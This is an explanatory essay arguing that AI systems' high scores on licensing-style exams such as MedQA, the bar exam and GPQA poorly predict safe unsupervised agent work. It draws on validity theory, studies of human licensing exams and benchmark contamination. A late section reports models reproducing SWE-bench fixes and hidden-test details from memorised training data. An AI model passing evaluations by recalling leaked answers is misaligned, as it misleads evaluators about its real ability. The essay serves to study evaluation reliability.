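# Why High Exam Scores Poorly Predict Whether an AI System Can Safely Work Alone

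## Exams, scores and AI systems that act alone

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. The companies that build them test them on many of the exams that people take to become doctors, lawyers or graduate students. In 2026 the best models correctly answer more than 90% of medical licensing questions, multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam and graduate-level science questions. Developers and journalists often take such scores as a sign that a model is ready for professional work. Some of that work may now go to systems that act before anyone checks them, and it is much less clear what anyone can learn about those systems from an exam score.

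A credential-style exam is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The questions come from, or imitate, the tests that admit people to a profession or course of study. Such an exam is one kind of benchmark, a standard set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models.

### How a model sits an exam

A script sends the model one question at a time as plain text, with the answer options and an instruction about how to write the reply. An invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam might run like this:

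> A 68-year-old man with high blood pressure started a new tablet three weeks ago. He feels well. A blood test shows potassium of 5.9 mmol/L (normal range 3.5 to 5.0); it was normal before he started. Which drug is he most likely taking?
>
> (A) Amlodipine  (B) Chlorthalidone  (C) Lisinopril  (D) Furosemide

The answer is C. Lisinopril makes the kidneys retain potassium, while chlorthalidone and furosemide tend to lower it and amlodipine has little effect on it. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a sentence in a set form. A second script finds that sentence, extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key, which contains only the letter. The testing company Vals AI describes almost the same procedure in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), including one version that first shows the model five worked examples. Nobody marks the reasoning, but it does affect the result. In *AI Achieves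 a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) stopped leading models from reasoning before they answered the American law school admission test, and accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points.

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so 189 right out of 198 gives 95.45%. Formatting errors can distort this score. In Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a results table for medical questions with four options, the model Command R+ scored 2.65%, although blind guessing would give about 25%. Vals AI notes that the model struggled to write its answers in the required format and sometimes left out the letter. The score probably reflects how well the model followed the format more than its medical knowledge. Essay exams avoid this problem, but a person or a second model has to grade the answers, so the score depends on the marking guide.

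### Scores in 2026

MedQA is a public collection of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise there. As of 16 April 2026, Vals AI ranked OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 (96.38%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.37%). Vals AI no longer runs the exam on new models because scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate one model from another. For example, o1 dates from 2024 and comes 88th, with 73%, on Vals AI's table for GPQA, a science exam.

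Scores also vary with the test set-up. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin gave three models 500 MedQA questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, GPT-5.2 scored 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Vals AI had recorded 95.41% for the same Claude model, on a different sample of questions and with extended reasoning switched on.

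The bar exam is the licensing exam for lawyers in the United States. Most reports about AI concern only the Multistate Bar Examination, one of three parts of the traditional exam, which has 200 multiple-choice questions over six hours (National Conference of Bar Examiners, 2026). In *Thomson* (2026), Chen, Parker and colleagues at Thomson Reuters measured scores of 95.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.6% for GPT-5.4. Written law exams leave AI systems a little more room to improve. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and their co-authors gave GPT-5.5 their own final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned marks from A+ to B+, which the professors called good but "far short of superhuman", according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

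MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law and medicine. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has ten options per question. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), which compiles other sites' figures, lists a score of 91.5% on MMLU-Pro for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

GPQA is an exam of graduate-level science questions that are "Google-proof", meaning hard to answer with a web search. Testers mostly use its "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists scores of 65% for people with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%.

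### From answering to acting

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or changing records, over many steps. It may be the same model that took the exam, with different software around it. A developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is finished.

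Suppose an agent renews prescriptions, and the man from the exam question asks for another 90 days of lisinopril. On the exam, somebody had already decided that potassium mattered and given the model the figure. The agent gets a request and a medical record. It has to think of looking for a potassium result, notice that the last one is two years old, and then choose among all the actions its tools allow, which are many more than the exam's four options. If it chooses badly, there is no answer key to check it against, and the pharmacy dispenses the tablets. The renewal also goes into the record, where the agent may read it next time as evidence that all was well.

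Tests built for agents try to capture some of this. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, which Artificial Analysis runs, the grader checks the final state of a company's databases and ignores what the agent wrote about its work. Chen and colleagues describe another test, in which agents have five tools and up to three hours to research a question of American law. An agent earns credit only if its answer satisfies every item on a rubric written by practising lawyers, because a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point.

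An AI system operates unsupervised when its actions take effect before anyone has reviewed them. An agent that renews prescriptions is supervised if a doctor reads and approves each renewal first. An agent that sends renewals straight to the pharmacy is unsupervised, even if a doctor audits one in ten the following week, because the patient may have taken the tablets by then. Utah began a trial of a prescription-renewal system in December 2025, but three months into the trial a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

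Safe conduct means staying within permissions and rules, avoiding serious harm, and stopping or asking when unsure. An agent that renews prescriptions might not be allowed to handle controlled drugs, issue new prescriptions or change treatment, but it still has to recognise which of the remaining cases need a doctor. One agent may know that lisinopril raises potassium and still renew it for a man who hasn't had a blood test in two years. Another may be unsure of the pharmacology and refer him to a doctor. The first agent would score higher on the exam, even though the patient is better off with the second. An ordinary multiple-choice exam also gives no marks for referring a question to someone else.

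### The inference in four premises

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, developed a two-step method for examining this kind of leap, which grew out of his 1990 essay on validation. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* summarises the method as writing out the whole chain of inferences from the observed score to the decision, then assessing how well the evidence supports it. On this account, validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score, so no exam is valid in itself. A MedQA score could be good evidence that a model will help a student revise but poor evidence that it should handle renewals.

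*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's framework, names four links in the chain: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For an AI system that has passed an exam, the argument then reads:

1. The score reflects correct answers honestly obtained.
2. It generalises to new questions of the same kind.
3. It extends to the real work.
4. It justifies the decision to let the system act alone.

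The Command R+ figure fails because of how it was scored. It also fails if the questions were in the model's training data, or if the model could choose the right letter without using medical knowledge. MedQA has been public since 2020, so any recent model may have been trained on its questions.

Generalisation treats the exam as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. With 198 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, the random choice of questions gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 percentage points. Seventeen models score within about three points of the top of Vals AI's GPQA list, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. It is much safer to conclude that they would all do very well on another 198 such questions. There is direct evidence for something similar in medicine. García-Hidalgo (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, all released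 in 2025, on the January 2026 exams that admit Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists to specialty training. The best configuration got 795 of 839 questions right, or 94.8%. The generalisation premise seems to hold reasonably well for the strongest models.

Extrapolation is harder, and the evidence is mixed. The NYU Langone and Texas researchers also compared the three general models with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on MedQA, and also in a blind review by twelve clinicians of answers to 100 real queries from physicians. In law, exam scores were a poor guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best bar score of any model that Chen and colleagues compared, yet it scored 55.5% on a benchmark of legal tasks for agents, the lowest of the seven large models, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.9%. *Safety, or Just Capability?*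 (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect such mismatches, which is that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge and not tool use or planning. Another is the problem of construct validity, because an exam may not measure the same quality in a model as in a person.

Whether a system should act alone depends on its average performance, how harmful its errors are, whether a later check would catch them, and what would happen if a person had to do the job instead. Two agents may both handle 99 in 100 prescription renewals correctly, but one fails by asking a needless question and the other by renewing a drug that harms the patient. Requiring a doctor's approval also carries risk, since a patient who waits a fortnight for a doctor may run out of tablets. Exam scores don't measure any of these things, so a rise in a model's MedQA accuracy from 90% to 97% is better evidence of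 medical knowledge but barely changes the case for letting it renew prescriptions alone.

### Who relies on the inference, and who disputes it

The best-known example comes from OpenAI, which announced in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Cyprus Mail's *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with 'human lawyers'* drew a conclusion about the profession from that exam result. Martinez (2024) re-examined the percentile and found that it relied on February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates had already failed once and scored lower than the general population of test takers. Compared with a July sitting, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and near the 48th on the essays. Compared with only those who had passed, it ranked below the middle, according to EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025). The original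 researchers had also graded the essays without the examiners' own guidelines, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. These criticisms concern scoring and the choice of comparison group, and later models have far exceeded GPT-4's multiple-choice score, so correcting its result does little to settle what a bar score is worth today.

Developers still use such scores to sell their products. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) launched a legal product by reporting that it had answered all 200 bar questions correctly, against 187 for ChatGPT 5.2, 184 for Gemini 3 Pro and 177 for Claude Opus 4.5. An adviser to the company called the result "a different category of tool". Descrybe concedes that any of the systems, including its own, may have seen the questions in training. Its more useful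 finding is that 49 of the rivals' 52 wrong answers were assertive, well structured and showed no sign of doubt, so a lawyer who relied on tone to decide what to check would have missed nearly all of them.

Neither company argued that its system should therefore work unchecked. The full argument, with all four premises, seldom appears in print. People more often state the early premises and leave readers to infer the decision. There is even less evidence that legislators reason this way. Kirk Cullimore, the Utah senator whose law made the prescription trial possible, defended it on grounds of cost and access in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. He added that automation should support human judgement and not replace it.

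The critics mostly accept that the scores are high. García-Hidalgo warns against treating them as equivalent evidence of human competence, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the exams for human candidates. Kim and Yoon (2025) question how far medical benchmarks reflect clinical ability. Chen and colleagues argue that the features that make a public benchmark reproducible also separate it from the messy, high-stakes work professionals do. They work for a company that sells legal software and keeps its own private tests, but the bar and agent scores in their tables support their argument.

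John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that accuracy could ever be enough. "Medicine isn't just about arriving at an answer", Whyte told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*. The association represents doctors, who have a professional stake in the outcome. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah system, had reported that the system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, a measure much closer to the job than a MedQA exam score. Still, at that rate, 10,000 renewals would produce 80 disagreements, and the percentage doesn't show who was right in each case or how much harm a wrong renewal would have done.

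## What an exam measures in a person and in a model

When a hospital hires a doctor who has just passed the licensing exam, it relies on many abilities the exam didn't test, such as reading the date on a blood test, keeping two patients' files apart and noticing when a case is too difficult. Exam designers can leave these out because almost anyone who gets through medical school and answers the questions correctly has them. A language model may give the same answers without having any of these abilities. Whether its score means the same thing as a doctor's is a question of construct validity.

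### Construct validity

A construct is the quality that designers want a test to measure, such as clinical competence. Nobody can observe competence directly, so designers use something observable, such as answers to written questions, as a sign of it. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting test scores as measures of the construct.

The term "construct validity" goes back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity because each takes a different kind of research. Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the subject. Predictive and concurrent validity concern a criterion, which is an outcome measured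 separately from the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual study: a researcher gives people the test, measures the criterion for the same people and computes a correlation, a number from -1 to +1 that shows how closely the two measures rise and fall together. If the criterion comes later, as complaints from patients do, the study tests predictive validity. Researchers need construct validity when no single outcome fully measures the quality they want to test. A doctor's complaint record is some evidence of competence, but a charming doctor with poor judgement may have a clean one.

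A reliable test gives similar results when the same candidate retakes it or takes another version. Bathroom scales that always read four kilos too high are reliable, even though they are wrong. If a model scores 96% on MedQA ten times in a row, the score is reliable, but we still don't know what ability it measures.

Psychologists check what an exam measures by comparing its scores with measures that work in different ways. Scores on a written exam in clinical reasoning should correlate with other measures of clinical reasoning, such as examiners' ratings of how candidates handle patients, which is called convergent evidence. They should correlate less with measures of other things, such as vocabulary, which is called discriminant evidence. If the exam scores followed vocabulary scores more closely than the examiners' ratings, the exam would probably be measuring how well people read. *Measuring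 what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, cites the psychologist Samuel Messick and treats construct validity as the overarching idea, to which predictive, content, convergent and discriminant evidence all contribute.

### Licensing exams and later work

Doctors' exam scores predict their patients' outcomes to a modest degree. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays among their patients. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of all patients died in that time, so the difference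 is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays.

The researchers also had ratings from the programmes that trained these doctors, including one for overall competence. They found no link between a high rating and deaths, readmissions or any other outcome they examined. This suggests that months of observation by supervisors are not necessarily more informative than an exam.

Two studies of Pennsylvania hospitals found links of similar size between patient deaths and doctors' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source of the MedQA questions. Both report the link per standard deviation in score; about two-thirds of candidates usually score within one standard deviation of the average. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023) covers 196,881 hospital stays and reports that each additional standard deviation went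 with 5.51% lower odds that the patient would die in hospital. USMLE (2023), the programme that runs the exam, cited this result as further support for the exam's role in licensing. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) covers 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad and whose patients had heart attacks or heart failure, and reports a 4% change in the risk of death per standard deviation. The American Board of Internal Medicine runs a separate test that doctors take throughout their careers. ABIM (2025) publicised a study in which patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower risk of death within seven days than patients of lower-scoring doctors at the same hospital.

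None of these researchers could assign exam scores at random, so people who score well may also differ in other ways that help patients. Still, several large data sets show the same pattern, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the exams as meaningless.

The best evidence about conduct comes from *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), in which Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors through their first two to twelve years of practice in Ontario and Quebec. Patients filed 1,116 complaints with the medical regulators, who upheld 696 of them after investigation. All the doctors had taken a written exam, with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 decision problems, and a practical exam, in which trained observers watched them examine and talk to people playing patients. For each part of these exams,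 the researchers calculated the factor by which the rate of upheld complaints rose when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower. A factor of 1 means no difference.

| Part of the exams | Any upheld complaint (95% interval) | Complaint about quality of care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) | 1.29 (0.92–1.80) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) | 1.77 (1.25–2.56) |
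| Practical: communication | 1.38 (1.18–1.62) | 1.38 (1.03–1.86) |
| Practical: history and physical examination | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) |
| Practical: diagnosis and management | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |

The clinical decision score predicted complaints best. That part of the exam tests only the points in a case where a mistake could affect the patient, and its scoring counts harmful actions as well as omissions. Tamblyn and colleagues think this choice of material may explain why it predicted complaints when two of the three practical scores, for taking a history and examining a patient, did not. Realistic tasks were therefore not enough by themselves. Multiple choice, the format of MedQA and GPQA, had a weaker link with complaints overall and no statistically significant link with complaints about quality of care. The communication score may be more useful than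 the table suggests, because it came from only three or four cases per candidate and was therefore quite unreliable, which tends to hide a real relationship.

Regulators upheld 4.26 complaints per 100 years of practice against doctors who scored in the bottom quarter for communication, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. Even at the higher rate, a typical doctor would work more than 20 years between upheld complaints. The score is therefore useful for comparing groups but poor at predicting which doctors will have complaints upheld against them.

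Professional discipline is the easiest outcome for researchers to count among lawyers. In *Does The Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) studied four American states that in the 1980s stopped letting graduates of one local law school practise without taking the bar exam. Rozema compared graduates from before and after the change, using lawyers in nearby states to allow for other trends. For the first ten years, the exam made little difference to the share of lawyers who were publicly sanctioned. After 25 years, the requirement had reduced that share from 5.1% to 3.9%. The same states also introduced an ethics exam or changed their rules on criminal records at about that time, so the bar exam may not account for the whole reduction.

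Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, report a much steeper relationship in California. They estimated that over 35 years the state would discipline 19% of lawyers who had scored 1330, 8.8% of those who had scored 1440 (the pass mark), and 3.7% of those with the average score of first-time passers. They had no individual scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission test result at the lawyer's law school, but graduates of different schools tend to enter different kinds of practice. As a check, they compared lawyers by the month they joined the bar, which roughly separates people who passed first time from people who had failed before. The discipline rates were about 3.8% for the first group and more than 12% for the second. They don't infer that low scores cause misconduct.

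*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) found no relationship between a state's pass mark and its rates of complaints, formal charges or discipline, using data from up to 48 jurisdictions. The comparison could easily miss a real effect, because a higher pass mark excludes only the candidates near the line and states differ in how readily they discipline lawyers. The result therefore doesn't flatly contradict the California estimates. The legal evidence is weaker than the medical evidence, and whatever link exists takes a decade or more to show.

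### What stands behind a human pass

Nearly everyone in these studies had finished years of professional education. The doctors had also worked under supervision. Canadian candidates needed a year of postgraduate training before they could take the practical exam, and the American hospital doctors had completed a residency, which is several years of treating patients under senior colleagues. The 8% difference in deaths is therefore between trained doctors. We can't use it to predict how patients would fare with someone who had only passed the written exam, because no medical board would license such a person.

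American lawyers come closer to that position, since most states let law graduates practise after the bar exam without an apprenticeship. Nevada is moving away from this arrangement. In May 2025, its Supreme Court approved a new licensing scheme that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

A model's exam score doesn't show whether the model has had supervised training. Developers do train models on practice tasks and correct their mistakes, and some of this may closely resemble the job, but a model could score 96% on MedQA with a great deal of such practice or none. A clinic can provide the supervision itself, as Utah did when it required a practitioner to authorise each prescription renewal. The evidence then comes from the trial and depends little on the exam.

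An exam for people also doesn't have to catch every unfit candidate, because those who pass remain personally accountable. Canadian regulators can take away a doctor's licence, and of the 240,707 California lawyers in Anderson and Muller's data, the state had disbarred 1,877. The threat of such sanctions encourages care, and the sanctions remove some of the people the exam should have stopped. A model has no licence or livelihood to lose, although the company that sells it could lose its business. The company can also correct a fault in every copy at once, which no medical board could do with doctors, but until it finds the fault, every clinic that uses the model is exposed to it. Accountability therefore depends on somebody noticing the error and tracing it to the system, and an exam score has no bearing on either.

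Exam scores are more informative about people partly because human memory is limited. A student can't memorise an answer to every question that might come up, so someone who answers 200 unfamiliar questions correctly has probably organised the subject in a way that will help with the next 200. A model's training data can include more medical text than any student could read, and the model may answer correctly because that data contained many similar cases or the same question. Recalling similar cases is legitimate, and experienced doctors do it often, but the possibility of recall makes a right answer weaker evidence that the model can work out a case unlike anything in its training data.

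Exam writers also design questions around human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which language models have had trouble with. An agent with a calculator avoids that weakness, but their other example is harder to dismiss. A human exam seldom repeats a question in different wordings, because a person who understands it once will normally understand it again. Minor changes of wording can alter a model's answer, and an ordinary exam doesn't test for this.

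Another assumption is that abilities go together. In people they do, though more loosely than one might expect. *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance and performance* (2003) reports correlations of 0.16 to 0.38 between a practical exam and the multiple-choice Step 2 of the American licensing exam. In the Canadian data, overall written and practical scores correlated at 0.40, but multiple choice and communication at only 0.10. These figures probably understate the connection in the general population, since everyone who takes such exams has already passed several rounds of academic selection. They also leave out basic abilities that all candidates share, such as remembering at the end of a conversation what the patient said at the start. No medical exam tests that ability, and a model would need a separate test for it.

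### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

If an exam measures the same quality in people and in models, the questions that many people get wrong should also be the ones that models get wrong. García-Hidalgo tested this with the January 2026 Spanish exams for entry to specialty training, using GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5. Each of these six setups answered once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to act as an expert. The best of the twelve resulting configurations scored 94.8%.

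For each of 828 questions, García-Hidalgo calculated the share of human candidates and the share of the twelve configurations that answered correctly. García-Hidalgo then ranked the questions by difficulty, once for people and once for models, and computed the rank correlation (ρ), which would be +1 if the two rankings were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated. The result was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.45. Other ways of selecting the models gave values between 0.31 and 0.40.

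The study includes a simulation of what to expect if models were simply stronger candidates, in which people and models differ along a single scale of ability and the models have the same advantage on every question. The simulated correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. It is well below 1, presumably because very strong candidates get most questions right, which leaves little difference in difficulty to compare. In the real data, all twelve configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly. The observed correlation of 0.40 is clearly lower than 0.63, so the models seem to have a different profile of strengths as well as a higher level of ability.

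A person who can answer an exam's hard questions can usually be trusted with the easy ones. This inference is weaker for models. The difference hardly matters on the exam, because the strongest models miss so few questions of any kind. It matters more for the parts of a job that exam writers left out because every human candidate would find them easy.

Questions with images were one weak spot. Even when the model received the image, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of the odds on other questions (odds ratio 0.33). A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would get about 86% of these right. When the researchers withheld the images, the odds ratio fell to 0.11, but the same model would still get about 68% right. An agent that reads scans or photographs of rashes could therefore be noticeably worse at its job than its overall score suggests.

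A simple classifier that used only surface features of the questions got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. Such crude cues can't account for the models' scores near 95%. In their 672 errors, the models chose the wrong answer most popular with people about as often as a baseline built on the plausibility of the options would predict. So there is no good evidence that the models either share or avoid people's particular misconceptions.

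The study covers only one year's exams and models from two companies, with a single run for each configuration, and several configurations are closely related. The 0.63 figure also depends on the simulation's assumptions. García-Hidalgo states that the findings don't establish clinical performance, so neither a score of 94.8% nor an unusual pattern of difficulty shows how well a model would treat patients.

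### How benchmark designers handle validity

Most AI benchmarks never had a profession behind them to supply the missing evidence, so much depends on how carefully their designers thought about validity. To check this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the least relevant. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed. Second reviewers repeated the exercise for 46 articles and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement), so small differences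 between the percentages mean little.

About 78% of the articles defined the quality they wanted to measure, but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Some 38% took at least part of their material from human exams or other existing sources, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested. The most relevant figure for unsupervised work is the 31% that compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Readers of the other articles have to guess whether a high score carries over to real use.

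The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the recent benchmarks for agents and many tests that AI companies design and run themselves.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure and its parts, and keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. Such a skill affected Command R+'s score on MedQA, where the model left out letters. The questions should represent the whole range of the task, and anyone who reuses an old data set should document its weaknesses. Designers should also check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the errors models make and explain why the benchmark is relevant to real applications.

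They apply their checklist to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They find that the benchmark is generally a valid measure of school mathematics, but they doubt that it measures logical reasoning. Similarly, MedQA is quite a good measure of how well a model answers medical licensing questions, but a doubtful measure of clinical competence.

An error analysis would be especially useful before anyone let a system act alone, because an accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes could harm a patient.

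### Prediction without resemblance

A defender of exam scores can accept nearly all of this and reply that a model doesn't need to resemble a person for its scores to be useful. Chess engines choose moves very differently from grandmasters, yet an engine's results in one tournament predict its results in the next very well. If models that score higher on MedQA also make fewer harmful mistakes with real prescriptions, the score is useful regardless of what it measures.

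I̶n̶ principle the reply is correct.

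## Leaked questions and shortcuts

The comparison with chess works because nobody can train an engine on next month's games, whereas a model may already have trained on the MedQA questions. Its score would then partly reflect recall of the exam, which predicts little about how well it would handle prescriptions. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. It threatens the first two premises of the argument, that the score reflects correct answers honestly obtained and that it generalises to new questions of the same kind.

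### From copied questions to shortcuts

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the question. Someone might post the lisinopril question and its answer on a student forum, and a developer might collect that page along with millions of others for training. The model can then learn to associate the question's text with the letter C.

A paraphrased copy of a question about lisinopril might describe a 71-year-old woman whose potassium rises after she starts ramipril, a closely related drug. The wording is quite different, but a model that learns to solve one question can solve the other. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other traces that may remain after a developer deletes the original question, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data.

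A developer can also train a model on material in a test's style without copying the test's actual questions, for example on thousands of invented cases that each contain one decisive clue. Medical students do much the same with practice books and learn real medicine from them. The risk is that the model also picks up habits that work only on exams, such as assuming the text contains everything it needs.

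A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the ability the question was meant to test, and it can work even when the question hasn't leaked. For example, a model might choose pneumonia because the text mentions fever and a cough, when it was supposed to read the X-ray. Even the list of options can give the answer away. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models saw the options but not the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points.

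### The arithmetic of a leaked exam

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers the rest with its true accuracy, a. Its observed score is then c + (1 − c)a.

Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a 200-question exam (c = 0.3) and answers 70% of the other questions correctly (a = 0.7). It gets all 60 memorised questions right, plus 98 of the other 140. Its total is 158, or 79%, which is nine percentage points higher than it would be without leakage.

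If a model has memorised a share c of the test questions, its score leaves out the same share of the errors it would make on new ones. A model that scored 96% on MedQA after memorising half the questions would have a true accuracy of 92%. It would get 8% of new questions wrong, twice its error rate on the test.

The formula assumes that the model always answers memorised questions correctly, but a model can see a question in training and still get it wrong. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on three copies of six entire benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained only on clean data. It would have scored 100% if it had perfectly recalled everything it saw. So c should count only the questions a model can recall, which may be far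 fewer than the questions in its training data.

### Searching the training text

A developer can look for leaked questions by splitting the exam and the training text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes, and searching for runs of tokens that appear in both. *MegaMath* (2025) describes checking a large collection of mathematical text against 12 benchmarks for shared runs of 13 tokens, which led to the removal of about 0.01% of the documents. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) used a looser rule, which flags two problems if their text is more than 90% similar, and found questions from a common mathematics test in most of the open training sets it examined.

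These searches miss most paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for paraphrases of test questions. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, selected the training texts closest to each question, and had another model judge whether each text posed essentially the same problem as the question. They found at least one match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried caught more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

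Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such text can raise a score. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Three models trained on this mix scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the replacements. Practice on one part of a test can therefore raise the score on the rest, even if none of the remaining questions has leaked.

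It is less clear how narrow this improvement is. Olmo 3 did no better on a related detective test, but its score there was close to chance anyway. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo's score on another programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than a narrow gain.

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test what a model has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the clearest recent case in coding. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original human fix, and 15 turns to get the same information out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3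 Flash. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini wrote out the fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

Contamination was easier to see because many of the tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description left out. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not mention, along with the software version that introduced it.

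Knowing the history of popular software helps a programmer, so relying on it isn't simply cheating. But that knowledge won't help an agent that works on a company's private code. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added no more text. Researchers can compare the model's accuracy on questions from before and after that date. Only the older questions could have leaked into its training data, so a clear drop in accuracy on the newer ones suggests contamination. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found that models had made substantial progress in mathematics, but also confirmed that contamination had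 affected earlier benchmarks.

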